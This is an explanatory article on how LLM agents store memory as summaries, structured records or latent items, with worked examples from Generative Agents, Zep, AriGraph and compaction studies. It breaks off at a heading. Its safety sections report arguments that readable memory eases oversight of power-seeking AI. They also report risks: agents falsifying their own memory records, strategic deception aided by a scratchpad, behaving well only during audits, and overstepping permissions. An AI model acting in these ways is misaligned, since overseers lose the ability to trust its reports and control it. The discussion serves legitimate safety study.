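# Natural-language and structured memory in LLM agents: what people can read and what is lost

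## How an agent stores what it has seen

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and passes back the results. An observation is anything the agent receives along the way, such as a user's message, the contents of a file, or the output of a tool. A long task produces more observations than the model can take in at once, so the agent has to store them, and the stored material is its memory.

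Natural-language memory consists of ordinary sentences, such as notes and summaries. Structured memory consists of facts in a fixed format that a program can query, such as the rows of a table or the links of a graph. An agent can also keep a complete, unaltered log of messages, actions and observations. Developers and researchers disagree about which of these to rely on. A summary is short and anyone can read it, but it leaves out details. Structured memory gives exact answers, but only about matters its designer foresaw. A full log keeps everything, but it soon grows too long for a person or a model to read through.

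### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents work in much the same way. The agent assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the agent runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

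The model retains nothing between calls. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness and define an agent's memory as an external repository that makes up for it. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call. The total amount of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, although the provider can reuse its earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

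The growth has to stop at the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. Providers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and count both what the model reads and what it writes. Windows are now very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input.

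Cost is one reason not to keep an agent's full history in the prompt. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for this model and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18, or $1.80 if the provider has all of it cached from the previous call. An agent that makes a hundred calls at that length spends at least $180 rereading its history.

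Accuracy is a weaker reason to store summaries instead of full text than it used to be. Models have tended to use long inputs less reliably than short ones, a decline that Anthropic describes as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff". But Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, relays OpenAI's scores on a test of finding eight items in a long text. The model scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. These are the developer's own figures, and finding an item is easier than reasoning over all the text around it. Even so, whether poor accuracy on long inputs justifies using summaries now depends on the model and the task.

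Even with a larger context window, an agent needs memory because its work continues across sessions, and each new session starts with an empty window. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that works on one codebase over a week of sessions. Without memory, it rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

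### Writing, updating and retrieval

An observation can drop out of memory at several points. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, separate them with three operations. Let $M_t$ be the memory at step $t$, $\phi_t$ the new material that the step produces, $o_t$ the current observation and $Q$ the task. Then

$$M^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(M^{\text{form}}_{t+1}), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q).$$

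$F$ writes new material into memory, $E$ updates what is there, and $R$ retrieves the items $m_t$ that the agent gives the model. The model then chooses its action based on $o_t$, $m_t$ and $Q$. A past event that has left no trace in these three inputs cannot affect the choice, whether it was lost during writing, updating or retrieval.

In the simplest case, writing to memory loses nothing, because $F$ adds every observation to the store. More often, $F$ extracts what the agent judges useful and discards the rest. The agent makes this judgement before anyone knows what later steps will need.

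When an agent updates its memory, it merges stored entries that look redundant, resolves contradictions and deletes entries that seem stale. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which classifies twelve memory systems by their parts, gives the example of MemoryBank. That system condenses repetitive daily records into summaries of events and weakens old memories along a forgetting curve borrowed from psychology. Merging can do damage that is hard to notice. For example, if two bug reports look like duplicates but differ in one detail, the merge may drop that detail even when it is important.

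When retrieval fails, the item is still in the store but never reaches the model. Many systems search by similarity of meaning, but a user's question is often a poor guide to what the agent needs. Du gives the example of the question "Why did that crash?", where the useful item is a crash log from two sessions earlier that may not resemble the question. A better query may find the item later, whereas information the agent deleted or never wrote down is lost unless the original record survives elsewhere.

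### Compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces an agent's working history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue within its context window. Observations most often become summaries during compaction, which Anthropic and OpenAI both build into their APIs.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes automatic compaction, which starts once the input passes 150,000 tokens unless the developer sets another threshold of at least 50,000. The default is about a sixth of what GPT-6 Astra accepts as input, so agents may well compact long before they reach a hard limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a second version wherever it is available, in which the developer's own program decides when to request a summary.

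Next the model writes the summary. Anthropic's default prompt states that the summary will replace the history and instructs the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The model must decide what is helpful. Developers can supply their own instructions, and the documentation gives the example of a prompt to preserve code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. Custom instructions replace the default completely, so a developer who uses this example unchanged loses the explicit request for the state of the task and the next steps.

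The summary then goes into a special block, and on later requests the interface drops every message before that block. The developer's program may still have the old messages on disk, but the model no longer receives them. Developers can keep the last few turns word for word and have the summary cover only the older ones. Even then, an instruction that the user gave at the start reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

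If the task goes on, the conversation grows long again, and this time it begins with a summary. Write $H_1, H_2, \dots$ for the successive stretches of history and $C$ for the summarizing step:

$$S_1 = C(H_1), \qquad S_2 = C(S_1, H_2), \qquad S_3 = C(S_2, H_3).$$

$S_2$ depends on the first stretch only through $S_1$. If the time of a failure is missing from $S_1$, the model can restore it in $S_2$ only by guessing or if the agent happened to observe it again. Du calls the cumulative effect summarization drift and gives the hypothetical example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives the first pass but is gone by the third. Also hypothetically, if every pass had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, independently of the other passes, 73% of such details would survive three passes and 35% would survive ten. Real passes are unlikely to be independent,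 since a detail stated prominently in one summary is more likely to survive the next.

Some forms of compaction don't produce text that people can read. Early versions of Codex had the model write an ordinary summary, which became the new starting point. Codex now calls an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item which, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". OpenAI's *Compaction* describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item could contain plain sentences or numbers, since encryption would make either unreadable. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes summaries and two methods that only remove material. One deletes content such as the results of old tool calls, and the other trims the history to a set percentage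 of its length.

### One observation in six forms

An invented case puts the forms side by side. A coding agent runs a test of an invoicing program 40 times, ten times in each of four time zones. The test fails in 3 of the 40 runs, and all three failures occur with the time zone set to Asia/Kolkata, where the program sometimes makes an invoice fall due a day late. The log line for one of them reads:

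`run 17  TZ=Asia/Kolkata  test_due_date  FAILED  expected 2026-03-31, got 2026-04-01`

A week later, a developer asks the agent which time zone to set in order to reproduce the failure. By then the agent can answer only from its memory.

| Form | What the memory holds | Which time zone? | How many failures in 40 runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | All 40 log lines, including the one above | Yes | Yes |
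| One-line summary | "The due-date test is flaky; it failed in 3 of 40 runs." | No | Yes |
| Extracted fact | "The due-date test fails only when the time zone is Asia/Kolkata." | Yes | No |
| Triple | (test_due_date, fails_only_in, Asia/Kolkata) | Yes | No |
| Table row | test: test_due_date; runs: 40; failures: 3; failing_zone: Asia/Kolkata | Yes | Yes |
| Latent memory | Arrays of numbers that the model computed while reading the log | Unknown until someone asks the model | Unknown until someone asks the model |

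A triple is one fact stored as subject, relation and object, the usual unit of a knowledge graph. Here it holds the same content as the extracted fact, in a form a program can search. Latent memory stores the model's internal numbers instead of words. The time zone may well be stored there, but nobody can check by reading the memory, which matters to anyone supervising the agent.

Suppose the agent has only the summary, which omits the time zone, and reruns the test ten times in UTC, one of the three zones where it always passed. It sees ten passes and may well report that the problem has gone away. With the zone in memory, it would run the test under Asia/Kolkata, where 3 in 10 runs failed. If that rate held, ten runs would show at least one failure about 97% of the time. Only the original text preserves the failure rate for that zone, because the table row gives the total number of runs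 but not the number in each zone.

The outcomes in the table depend on what each writer or designer chose to record, so they don't rank the forms. The summary fails because its writer thought "flaky" was enough, when five more words would have answered the question. The row succeeds because someone included a column for the failing zone. Without that column, the row would be as useless to the developer as the summary. The writer and the designer both had to guess what people would ask later, and information theory limits how well any such guess can do.

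### A range of forms

These forms are also less separate than the example suggests. Hu and colleagues place sentences, triples and table rows in one class, token-level memory, which consists of discrete units that people can inspect and edit. (Their other two classes are latent memory and parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights.) They sort token-level systems by how the units connect. Flat memory is a collection of separate items. Planar memory links items within one layer, as a graph, a tree or a table does. Hierarchical memory has several linked layers, for instance raw documents at the bottom and condensed versions above them.

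Many designs fall between free prose and a strict database. A text file with headings such as "Known failures" and "What the user asked for" has a little structure. A program can find the right heading, but the text under it is ordinary prose. A-MEM, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues classify, adds more structure by using a model to produce summaries, keywords and tags, and then linking notes on related matters. It could tag the sentence about the due-date test "time zone" and link it to a note about the invoicing program. Zep is more structured still. It extracts triples and attaches dates to them, so that the graph can show when a fact stopped being true. It also stores the raw messages.

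That last combination is common. Of the twelve systems in the classification, eleven take in raw messages. Five of those also extract summaries, and one, Zep, also extracts a graph. Several of these systems later merge or filter what they store, so the messages may not stay raw. Only Mem0ᵍ, the graph version of Mem0, relies on graph extraction alone. Du also finds that hybrid stores are the norm in production. Builders therefore usually combine prose and records, and decide which details get their own field, which go into sentences, and how long the raw text stays available.

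## The case for storing memory in natural language

In the invoicing example, someone had to think of a column for the failing time zone before anyone asked about it. An agent that keeps its memory in sentences can note the time zone today and a user's preferred style of commit message tomorrow, in the same file, without anyone defining these kinds of fact in advance. It still has to judge what is worth writing down.

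Language models already read and write sentences, so no program has to translate between the model and a memory stored in natural language. People can also read the memory without any special tool. Several authors see this as a safety advantage, because people can check what an agent has recorded about its goals and actions.

### Generative Agents

Much of the later work on natural-language memory goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a village of 25 characters and used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to decide what each would do. Every character had a memory stream, a growing list of sentences, each stored with the times it was created and last retrieved. Most entries were observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". The simulation stored the village itself as a tree of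 places and objects, which a program had to convert into sentences ("there is a stove in the kitchen") before the model could use it. Storing memory as sentences avoids this conversion.

The stream soon outgrew the model's context window, and summarizing all of it worked badly. When a user asked Isabella, who runs a cafe, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a bland answer about event collaborations and cleanliness. When the model was given a selection of relevant entries instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

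To make the selection, the program scores every entry on three measures. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the entry is created. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the current situation, which the program calculates from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then adds them up:

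$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The model receives the highest-scoring entries that fit in its context window.

Suppose Isabella's memory stream holds only three entries when a customer asks about the party. The hours, ratings and similarities below are invented, and each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

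| Entry | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Isabella and Maria are planning a Valentine's Day party | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 6 | 0.970 → 0.77 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.97 |

The conversation about the party scores highest overall although it is the oldest entry. Its recency score of 0 depends on the other entries in the stream. If there were also an entry last retrieved a week ago, the score would be 0.81. But the importance rating never changes. The model rates the empty refrigerator before anyone knows whether it will matter, and the entry keeps its 3 even on the morning of the party, when Isabella needs milk for a dozen guests. Relevance can make up for a low rating, but only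 if the question resembles the entry.

### Reflections and what they added

The characters generalized poorly from observations alone. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore had the program write more general statements, called reflections, and store them in the stream alongside the observations.

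Reflection starts once the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The program shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for three high-level questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. For each question, it retrieves relevant entries, numbers them, and asks for five insights, each with the numbers of the entries that support it. One insight, supported by entries 1, 2, 8 and 15, was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores the insight with pointers to those entries, so a reader can trace it back to what Klaus saw and did. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who is also absorbed in research.

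To measure what each kind of memory contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two simulated days, with 25 questions about themselves, their memories, plans and reactions, and their conclusions about others. They then removed access to parts of the memory and asked again. Crowdworkers also studied each character's life and memory stream and answered in its place. A hundred other people ranked the answers by believability, and a rating system similar to the one used in chess turned the rankings into scores.

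| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. Access to observations raised the rating by 4.43 points, plans added 1.24 and reflections another 3.01. Without reflections, for example, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday, though she had talked to him many times. With them, she suggested books or software about mathematical music composition.

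The experiment is good evidence that agents benefit from having memories and drawing conclusions from them. It is weak evidence for storing those memories as sentences, because no version stored the same facts in a table or a graph. The raters also judged how believable the answers were, which does not show that they were true.

### What later systems kept

Most memory systems that work by retrieval still use this scoring scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *UXAgent* (2025), which simulates people trying out a website, keeps all three measures and adds a weight for the type of memory. It gives recency more weight when the simulated user has to act quickly and relevance more weight when there is time to reason. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also stores observations as sentences and has a model estimate their importance.

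Coding agents also store memory as sentences but handle them more simply. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, for instance about a user's corrections and preferences. Both kinds are plain text. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the user's instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's index file, whichever is less. Claude opens its more detailed notes only when it needs them. Unlike the characters in the village, who record everything, Claude saves only what it expects to be useful in a future conversation.

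Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk after each compaction, so Anthropic advises users to move lasting instructions from the conversation into that file. A memory written in sentences can grow this way without any change of format, but Claude follows longer files less reliably, so Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file.

Codex writes its memory files in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the files include summaries, durable entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier conversations. Keeping the evidence next to the conclusions serves the same purpose as the pointers in the village. OpenAI leaves the feature off by default and tells teams to use separate documentation for any rule that must always apply.

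### Why readable memory might make agents safer

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) base an argument about oversight on agents like those in the village. They define a language agent as a language model together with files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program feeds these sentences to the model, which chooses actions based on them. Someone who reads the files can therefore learn what the agent is trying to do and how it intends to do it. The model's internal computations remain obscure, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the workings of neurons are obscure too, and people still explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

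Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the possible benefit with estimates rather than measurements. Carlsmith estimated in 2021 that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence, there is about a 10% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results. His estimate includes a 40% chance that an AI's attempts to gain power, once they occur, end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the 40% to 4% because they expect readable plans to make such attempts much easier to detect and stop, perhaps with automated checks by weaker AI systems. That change alone would lower the total from about 10% to about 1%. They get 0.05% by also assuming that it is easier to give the right goal to an agent that takes goals in plain language, and 1.9% with milder assumptions throughout.

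The argument depends on whether the stored sentences govern what the agent does. Developers of current products are more cautious about this than the philosophers are. In its documentation, Anthropic writes that Claude treats its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. It advises users who need to block an action in every case to write a hook, a small program that runs regardless of what the model decides. A supervisor who reads the memory can therefore learn which instructions the agent has received, but not whether it will follow them.

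A more worrying possibility is that the model has goals of its own and works toward them through the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this unlikely for two reasons. The model doesn't know that its answers steer an agent, so it has no reason to slant them. And because its weights don't change during use, it could pursue a long plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first reason no longer holds. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that gives Claude a directory of memory files, describes an automatically added instruction to check memory before doing anything else, record progress, and expect that the context window may be reset at any moment. A model that reads this knows it is running an agent with a memory. The second reason is stronger, but it assumes that everything the agent carries forward is readable and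 that the model writes its plans plainly. The first assumption fails for Codex, which carries forward an encrypted item after compaction.

Park and colleagues found readable memory useful for checking on their characters. By the end of the simulation, 13 of the 25 knew about Isabella's party. For each character who claimed to know, the researchers searched the memory stream for the conversation in which the character had heard about it, and found that none had made it up. They also identified 6 invented answers among 453 about whether the characters knew each other. But the simulated village ran for two days, and no character was trying to hide anything. Experiments on oversight are needed to find out whether people can catch an agent that misbehaves over a long task.

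Even if the argument succeeds, it supports tables as much as sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare readable files with neural networks that map what they perceive directly to actions, and a supervisor can also read the table row from the invoicing example. Sentences work better when an agent records something that no designer expected, such as an unusual plan, because a fixed set of columns may have no place for it. The argument is also limited to catastrophes in which people lose control, as Kirk-Giannini said in reply to Yum's 2024 objection that aligning AI systems makes them more useful to people who want to cause harm.

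### DeChant's principles and the risks of memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, is less optimistic about memory itself. He distinguishes two ways in which people might understand an agent's episodic memory, its record of events in which it took part. A memory is directly interpretable if it is stored in a form that people understand at once, such as video, images or ordinary language. It is indirectly interpretable if it is stored in compressed form but can yield accurate summaries and answers when people ask. DeChant expects most memories to be of the indirect kind, because raw formats, especially video, will usually be too large to search and use. He still recommends starting with natural-language descriptions, because they make it easier for researchers to see how particular memories affect an agent's behaviour.

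He proposes four principles for safe memory. Current memory files satisfy most of them.

| Principle | DeChant's reason | Memory files in current agents |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret memories | They need to know what the agent has done | Claude Code and Codex store text that users can open |
| Users can add and delete memories | They can protect privacy and influence later plans | Claude Code allows any edit; OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits in Codex |
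| Memories are separable from the rest of the system | Users can then delete them completely | The files sit outside the model, on the user's computer or in the developer's storage |
| Agents cannot edit memories | The record stays accurate | Claude can rewrite, rename and delete its own memory files |

OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which documents a Codex feature that builds memories from captures of the user's screen, allows users to delete memory files or parts of them but tells them not to add new information.

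Practice departs furthest from DeChant on his last principle. He worries that an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its work might find it easier to improve the record than the work. But an agent that can never change its notes can't correct one that has become false. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a compromise for agents that the company hosts. A log records every change along with the agent and session responsible, and developers can restore earlier versions or make a store read-only for some agents. An agent can still make a false edit, but anyone who checks the log can see the change.

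DeChant also argues that memory creates risks even when people can read it. An agent that deceives people over a long period has to keep track of what it did and what it told them, which memory makes possible. He cites an early experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people strategically about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. The scratchpad held the model's reasoning, so it is only a rough stand-in for memory. Memory could also help an agent notice when safety audits take place or what they test, and behave well only then.

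Some of the risks don't require bad intentions. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go to the neighbour's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's apartment on its own, because it never understood that the owner had asked for permission. Remembered episodes might also lead a model to ignore its safety training, as examples in a prompt can.

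Memory also creates a privacy risk, since a household robot could remember things about the family that a relative, a company or a government would like to know. Storing memories in plain text makes this worse because an intruder can read whatever a supervisor can. OpenAI warns Chronicle users that other programs on their computer can access the memory files. On the other hand, DeChant points out that it is easier to withhold an agent's own history from it than general knowledge, which it can find on the internet. People who control the memory can decide which parts of its past an agent can use.

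### Inferences that read like observations

Sentences are easy to read, but readers can still misinterpret them. In Park and colleagues' simulated village, the college had a one-person bathroom labelled a "dorm bathroom". Some characters walked in while it was occupied, since dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest that calling it a "one-person bathroom" would have prevented this. Anthropic similarly tells users to write "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly". More precise wording helps, but the writer has to notice that a phrase could be misunderstood.

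Precise wording alone doesn't show whether a statement is an observation or a guess. To illustrate reflection, Park and colleagues print a list of statements from Klaus's memory. The first, that he is writing a research paper, was an observation. The second, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, was the program's own conclusion from an earlier reflection. The two sentences look alike, and the model cited both as evidence that Klaus is dedicated to his research, so it was partly relying on its own earlier guess. The stored pointers would let a person discover this, but the model was given only the sentences.

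Characters also added details when they spoke. Isabella correctly said that a neighbour was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, apparently because the model's training data included the economist with that name. Conversations go into the memory stream, so a listener could have stored these made-up details as something a friend had said.

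Current agents face the same problem. Anthropic adds an instruction for its memory tool to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" in memory, but this doesn't require the model to keep facts and thoughts apart. The documentation does address one case, which is that in software projects spanning several sessions, the agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, not when it has finished the code. Without that rule, "login page complete" could mean either that the code was finished or that the page had been tested.

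In the invoicing example, an agent might notice that Kolkata is five and a half hours ahead of UTC and write, "The due-date test fails because the program mishandles half-hour time zones." The log shows only which runs failed, so this explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one. An agent in a later session could treat it as fact and spend hours on the wrong part of the code. A better note would be, "The test failed in 3 of 10 runs under Asia/Kolkata (see the log). The program may mishandle half-hour time zones, but this has not been tested."

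Natural language can thus express the difference, as well as degrees of confidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a model could attach a probability to each stored belief, much as the model in the village attached an importance rating to each memory. But the agent has to follow such a convention every time it writes a note. A program can reject a table row with an empty source column, but a person or another model has to read the notes to find a sentence that doesn't give its evidence.

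## The case for storing memory in structured records

A program can do several things with structured memory that it can't do with prose, such as rejecting a row with an empty source column. Suppose an agent has learned that a compound binds to its target with an affinity of 47.3 nM. If the agent stores this in a prose summary, the number could be changed or dropped each time the summary is rewritten. In a record, it stays the same until someone changes it, and a program can find it by a key, such as the compound's name and the property, without searching the rest of the agent's memory.

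A program can also mark an old fact as out of date and keep it next to the new one, so the agent can answer questions about both past and present. It can check entries before storing them, too. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) describes a system in which a model sorts what it reads into nine types, such as person, event, preference and goal. A validation step rejects output that uses an undefined type or contains a broken link. This step checks only the form of an entry, so if the model wrote that the due-date test fails only in UTC, the program would accept the entry even if that were wrong.

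Graphs also support queries that join several facts, as the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes. In the invoicing example, one record might link a client to its billing office, another might link that office to the Asia/Kolkata time zone, and a third might link the time zone to the failing test. A program can follow these links to list every client whose invoices may fall due a day late, even though nobody wrote that list.

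Hu and colleagues consider explainability a main advantage of structured memory, along with its support for complex relational queries. This is plausible for a single answer, because a person can look up the records behind it and check each one. It is less convincing for a whole store. Rusu and colleagues built one graph from the conversations behind 500 test questions, and it had 27,021 nodes and 46,538 links. A supervisor can't read all of that, so they have to know what to query. Someone reading a page of notes may come across a problem they weren't looking for.

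### How Zep turns messages into a graph

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zep* how their company's memory service builds a graph that keeps track of time. In an invented example, a developer writes to the agent on 2 March 2026, "The billing office runs on Kolkata time." On 20 April, she writes, "The billing office switched to Singapore time yesterday."

Zep first stores each message unchanged, with the time it was sent. A model then reads the message and the four before it, and lists the entities that the new message mentions. In the first message these are the developer, the billing office and Kolkata time. The instructions forbid separate entities for dates, actions and relationships. A further pass checks for entities that the model missed or made up.

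Next, Zep searches the graph for existing entities with similar names or descriptions, and a model decides whether any of them refers to the same thing as the new one. If the graph already contains "the billing team's office", Zep merges the two into one entity with the more complete name and an updated description. Rusu and colleagues instead merge two entities of the same type automatically if they share a title or their embeddings have a similarity above 0.92.

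The model then extracts facts, each of which must connect two different entities. A fact consists of a short label, such as USES_TIME_ZONE, and a sentence with the details, so a Zep record contains some natural language. To avoid duplicates, Zep compares each new fact with those it already holds about the same two entities. It then adds the results to the graph using prewritten database commands, because commands written by a model could be inconsistent or wrong.

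Each fact has up to four dates. Two give the period in which it was true, and two show when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it as out of date. After the second message, a model notices that the two time zones contradict each other, and Zep ends the old fact on the day the new one began:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing office, USES_TIME_ZONE, Asia/Kolkata | 2 March | 19 April | 2 March | 20 April |
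| billing office, USES_TIME_ZONE, Asia/Singapore | 19 April | | 20 April | |

A developer who investigates an invoice from 31 March can find out that the office was on Kolkata time that day. If the store held only the latest value, she would find Singapore time instead. If the agent used Kolkata time on the evening of 19 April, the last two columns show that nobody had yet told it about the change.

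The accuracy of the dates depends on how well the model reads the messages. Under Zep's instructions, a fact stated in the present tense starts on the date of the message. The office may have used Kolkata time for ten years, but if the message came after February, a search about a February invoice would find no record valid for that month. Zep also gives priority to newer information, so a mistaken message can lead it to mark a true fact as no longer valid, although the old fact and both messages remain in the store.

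When a user asks a question, Zep searches by meaning, by exact words and by links in the graph. It then converts the results back into text for the model, with a date range beside each fact. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes this design for ignoring time during retrieval. A question about March, for example, does not make the search favor facts that were true in March.

Zep still presents this way of handling old facts as central to its product. According to its *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?*, "superseded facts are invalidated, not deleted". Mem0ᵍ does the same with outdated relationships, according to *GASim* (2026).

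### AriGraph in text games

*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier agent, Ariadne, that deletes outdated facts from its memory. Ariadne plays games by reading descriptions of its surroundings and choosing commands. In Treasure Hunt, it follows keys and notes through 12 rooms. In Cleaning, it returns 11 misplaced items to their proper rooms. In Cooking, it has to find a recipe and follow it without a mistake.

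At each step, a model converts the new description into triples of at most seven words, such as "key, is in, locker". The instructions require it to mark assumptions as such, so that "John could be the winner" does not become "John will be the winner". The model then looks for existing triples that the new ones replace. When the player picks up a broom, "broom, is in, inventory" replaces "broom, is on, floor". The agent also stores the full description and links it to the triples extracted from it.

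To retrieve a memory, the agent finds triples related to its current situation and follows their links to others. It then ranks the stored descriptions. If a description produced $N$ triples and the search found $n$ of them, its score is

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n}{N}\log_2 N.$$

A description scores 1.5 if four of its eight triples are found, and 1 if it has only two triples and both are found. A description that produced a single triple scores 0, since its text probably adds little to the triple. The graph also lets a program plan a route to any known room and list the exits the agent hasn't tried. If the memory were made of sentences, a model would have to read them to work out the route and the untried exits.

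Anokhin and colleagues compared this memory with several others, using GPT-4 and the same planning component throughout. A score of 1 means the agent completed the game.

| Memory | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Repeated summaries | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Retrieval of similar observations | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Memory design from *Generative Agents* | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
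| Reflexion (learns from failed attempts) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph without stored descriptions | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The last row is the most useful for comparing forms of memory. The triples recorded the locations of objects well but the recipe poorly. Without the original descriptions, the agent therefore did worse at Cooking, where it needs the recipe's exact contents, but better at Cleaning, where it mainly needs to know where things are now.

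These games suit a graph unusually well because they consist of rooms, exits and objects. Part of the advantage came from the list of untried exits, which relied on hand-written rules. Without that list, the agent scored 0.87 in Treasure Hunt and Cooking, still ahead of every rival except Reflexion. The scores average the best three of five attempts, which hides failures. They are also weak evidence about current models. A full history came to about 14,000 tokens after 150 steps, a small fraction of a current context window, so an agent that kept everything would probably do much better today.

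### Zahn and Chana's keyed records

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, compare structured records with compaction. They propose what they call Knowledge Objects, each consisting of a subject $s$, a predicate $p$ (the property or relation), an object or value, and information about the source. A program computes the key for each record from the first two:

$$\text{key} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{normalize}(s) \,\|\, \text{normalize}(p)).$$

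SHA-256 is a standard function that converts any text into a fixed-length string, and the same text always gives the same string. When a user asks a question, a small model picks out the subject and predicate, a program fetches the record with the matching key, and a larger model writes the answer. Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.002 per question, however many records the store holds. Placing 7,000 facts in the prompt costs $0.57 per question.

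In the first compaction experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 2,000 invented pharmacological facts, such as the affinity of compound DRG-0042 for target TGT-017, and reduced them from 111,000 characters to a summary of about 3,000. Asked about 20 of the facts, it answered 40% correctly from the summary and said it lacked the information for the other 60%. The keyed records gave the correct answer to every question.

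The second experiment concerned instructions. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project constraints through a conversation of 88 turns, stating each one once. They chose constraints that differ from common practice, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of 3, or a ban on the database Redis after an incident at the client. The conversation then went through three compactions, with more work in between. The results are averages over five runs:

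| Compactions | Total compression | Correct | Partly correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The keyed records again scored 100%. Zahn and Chana consider lost constraints more dangerous than lost facts, because a model that has lost a constraint confidently applies the usual defaults. When someone asks for a missing number, the model can reply that it doesn't have it, but nobody may think to check whether the ban on Redis is still in memory.

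### Checking the study

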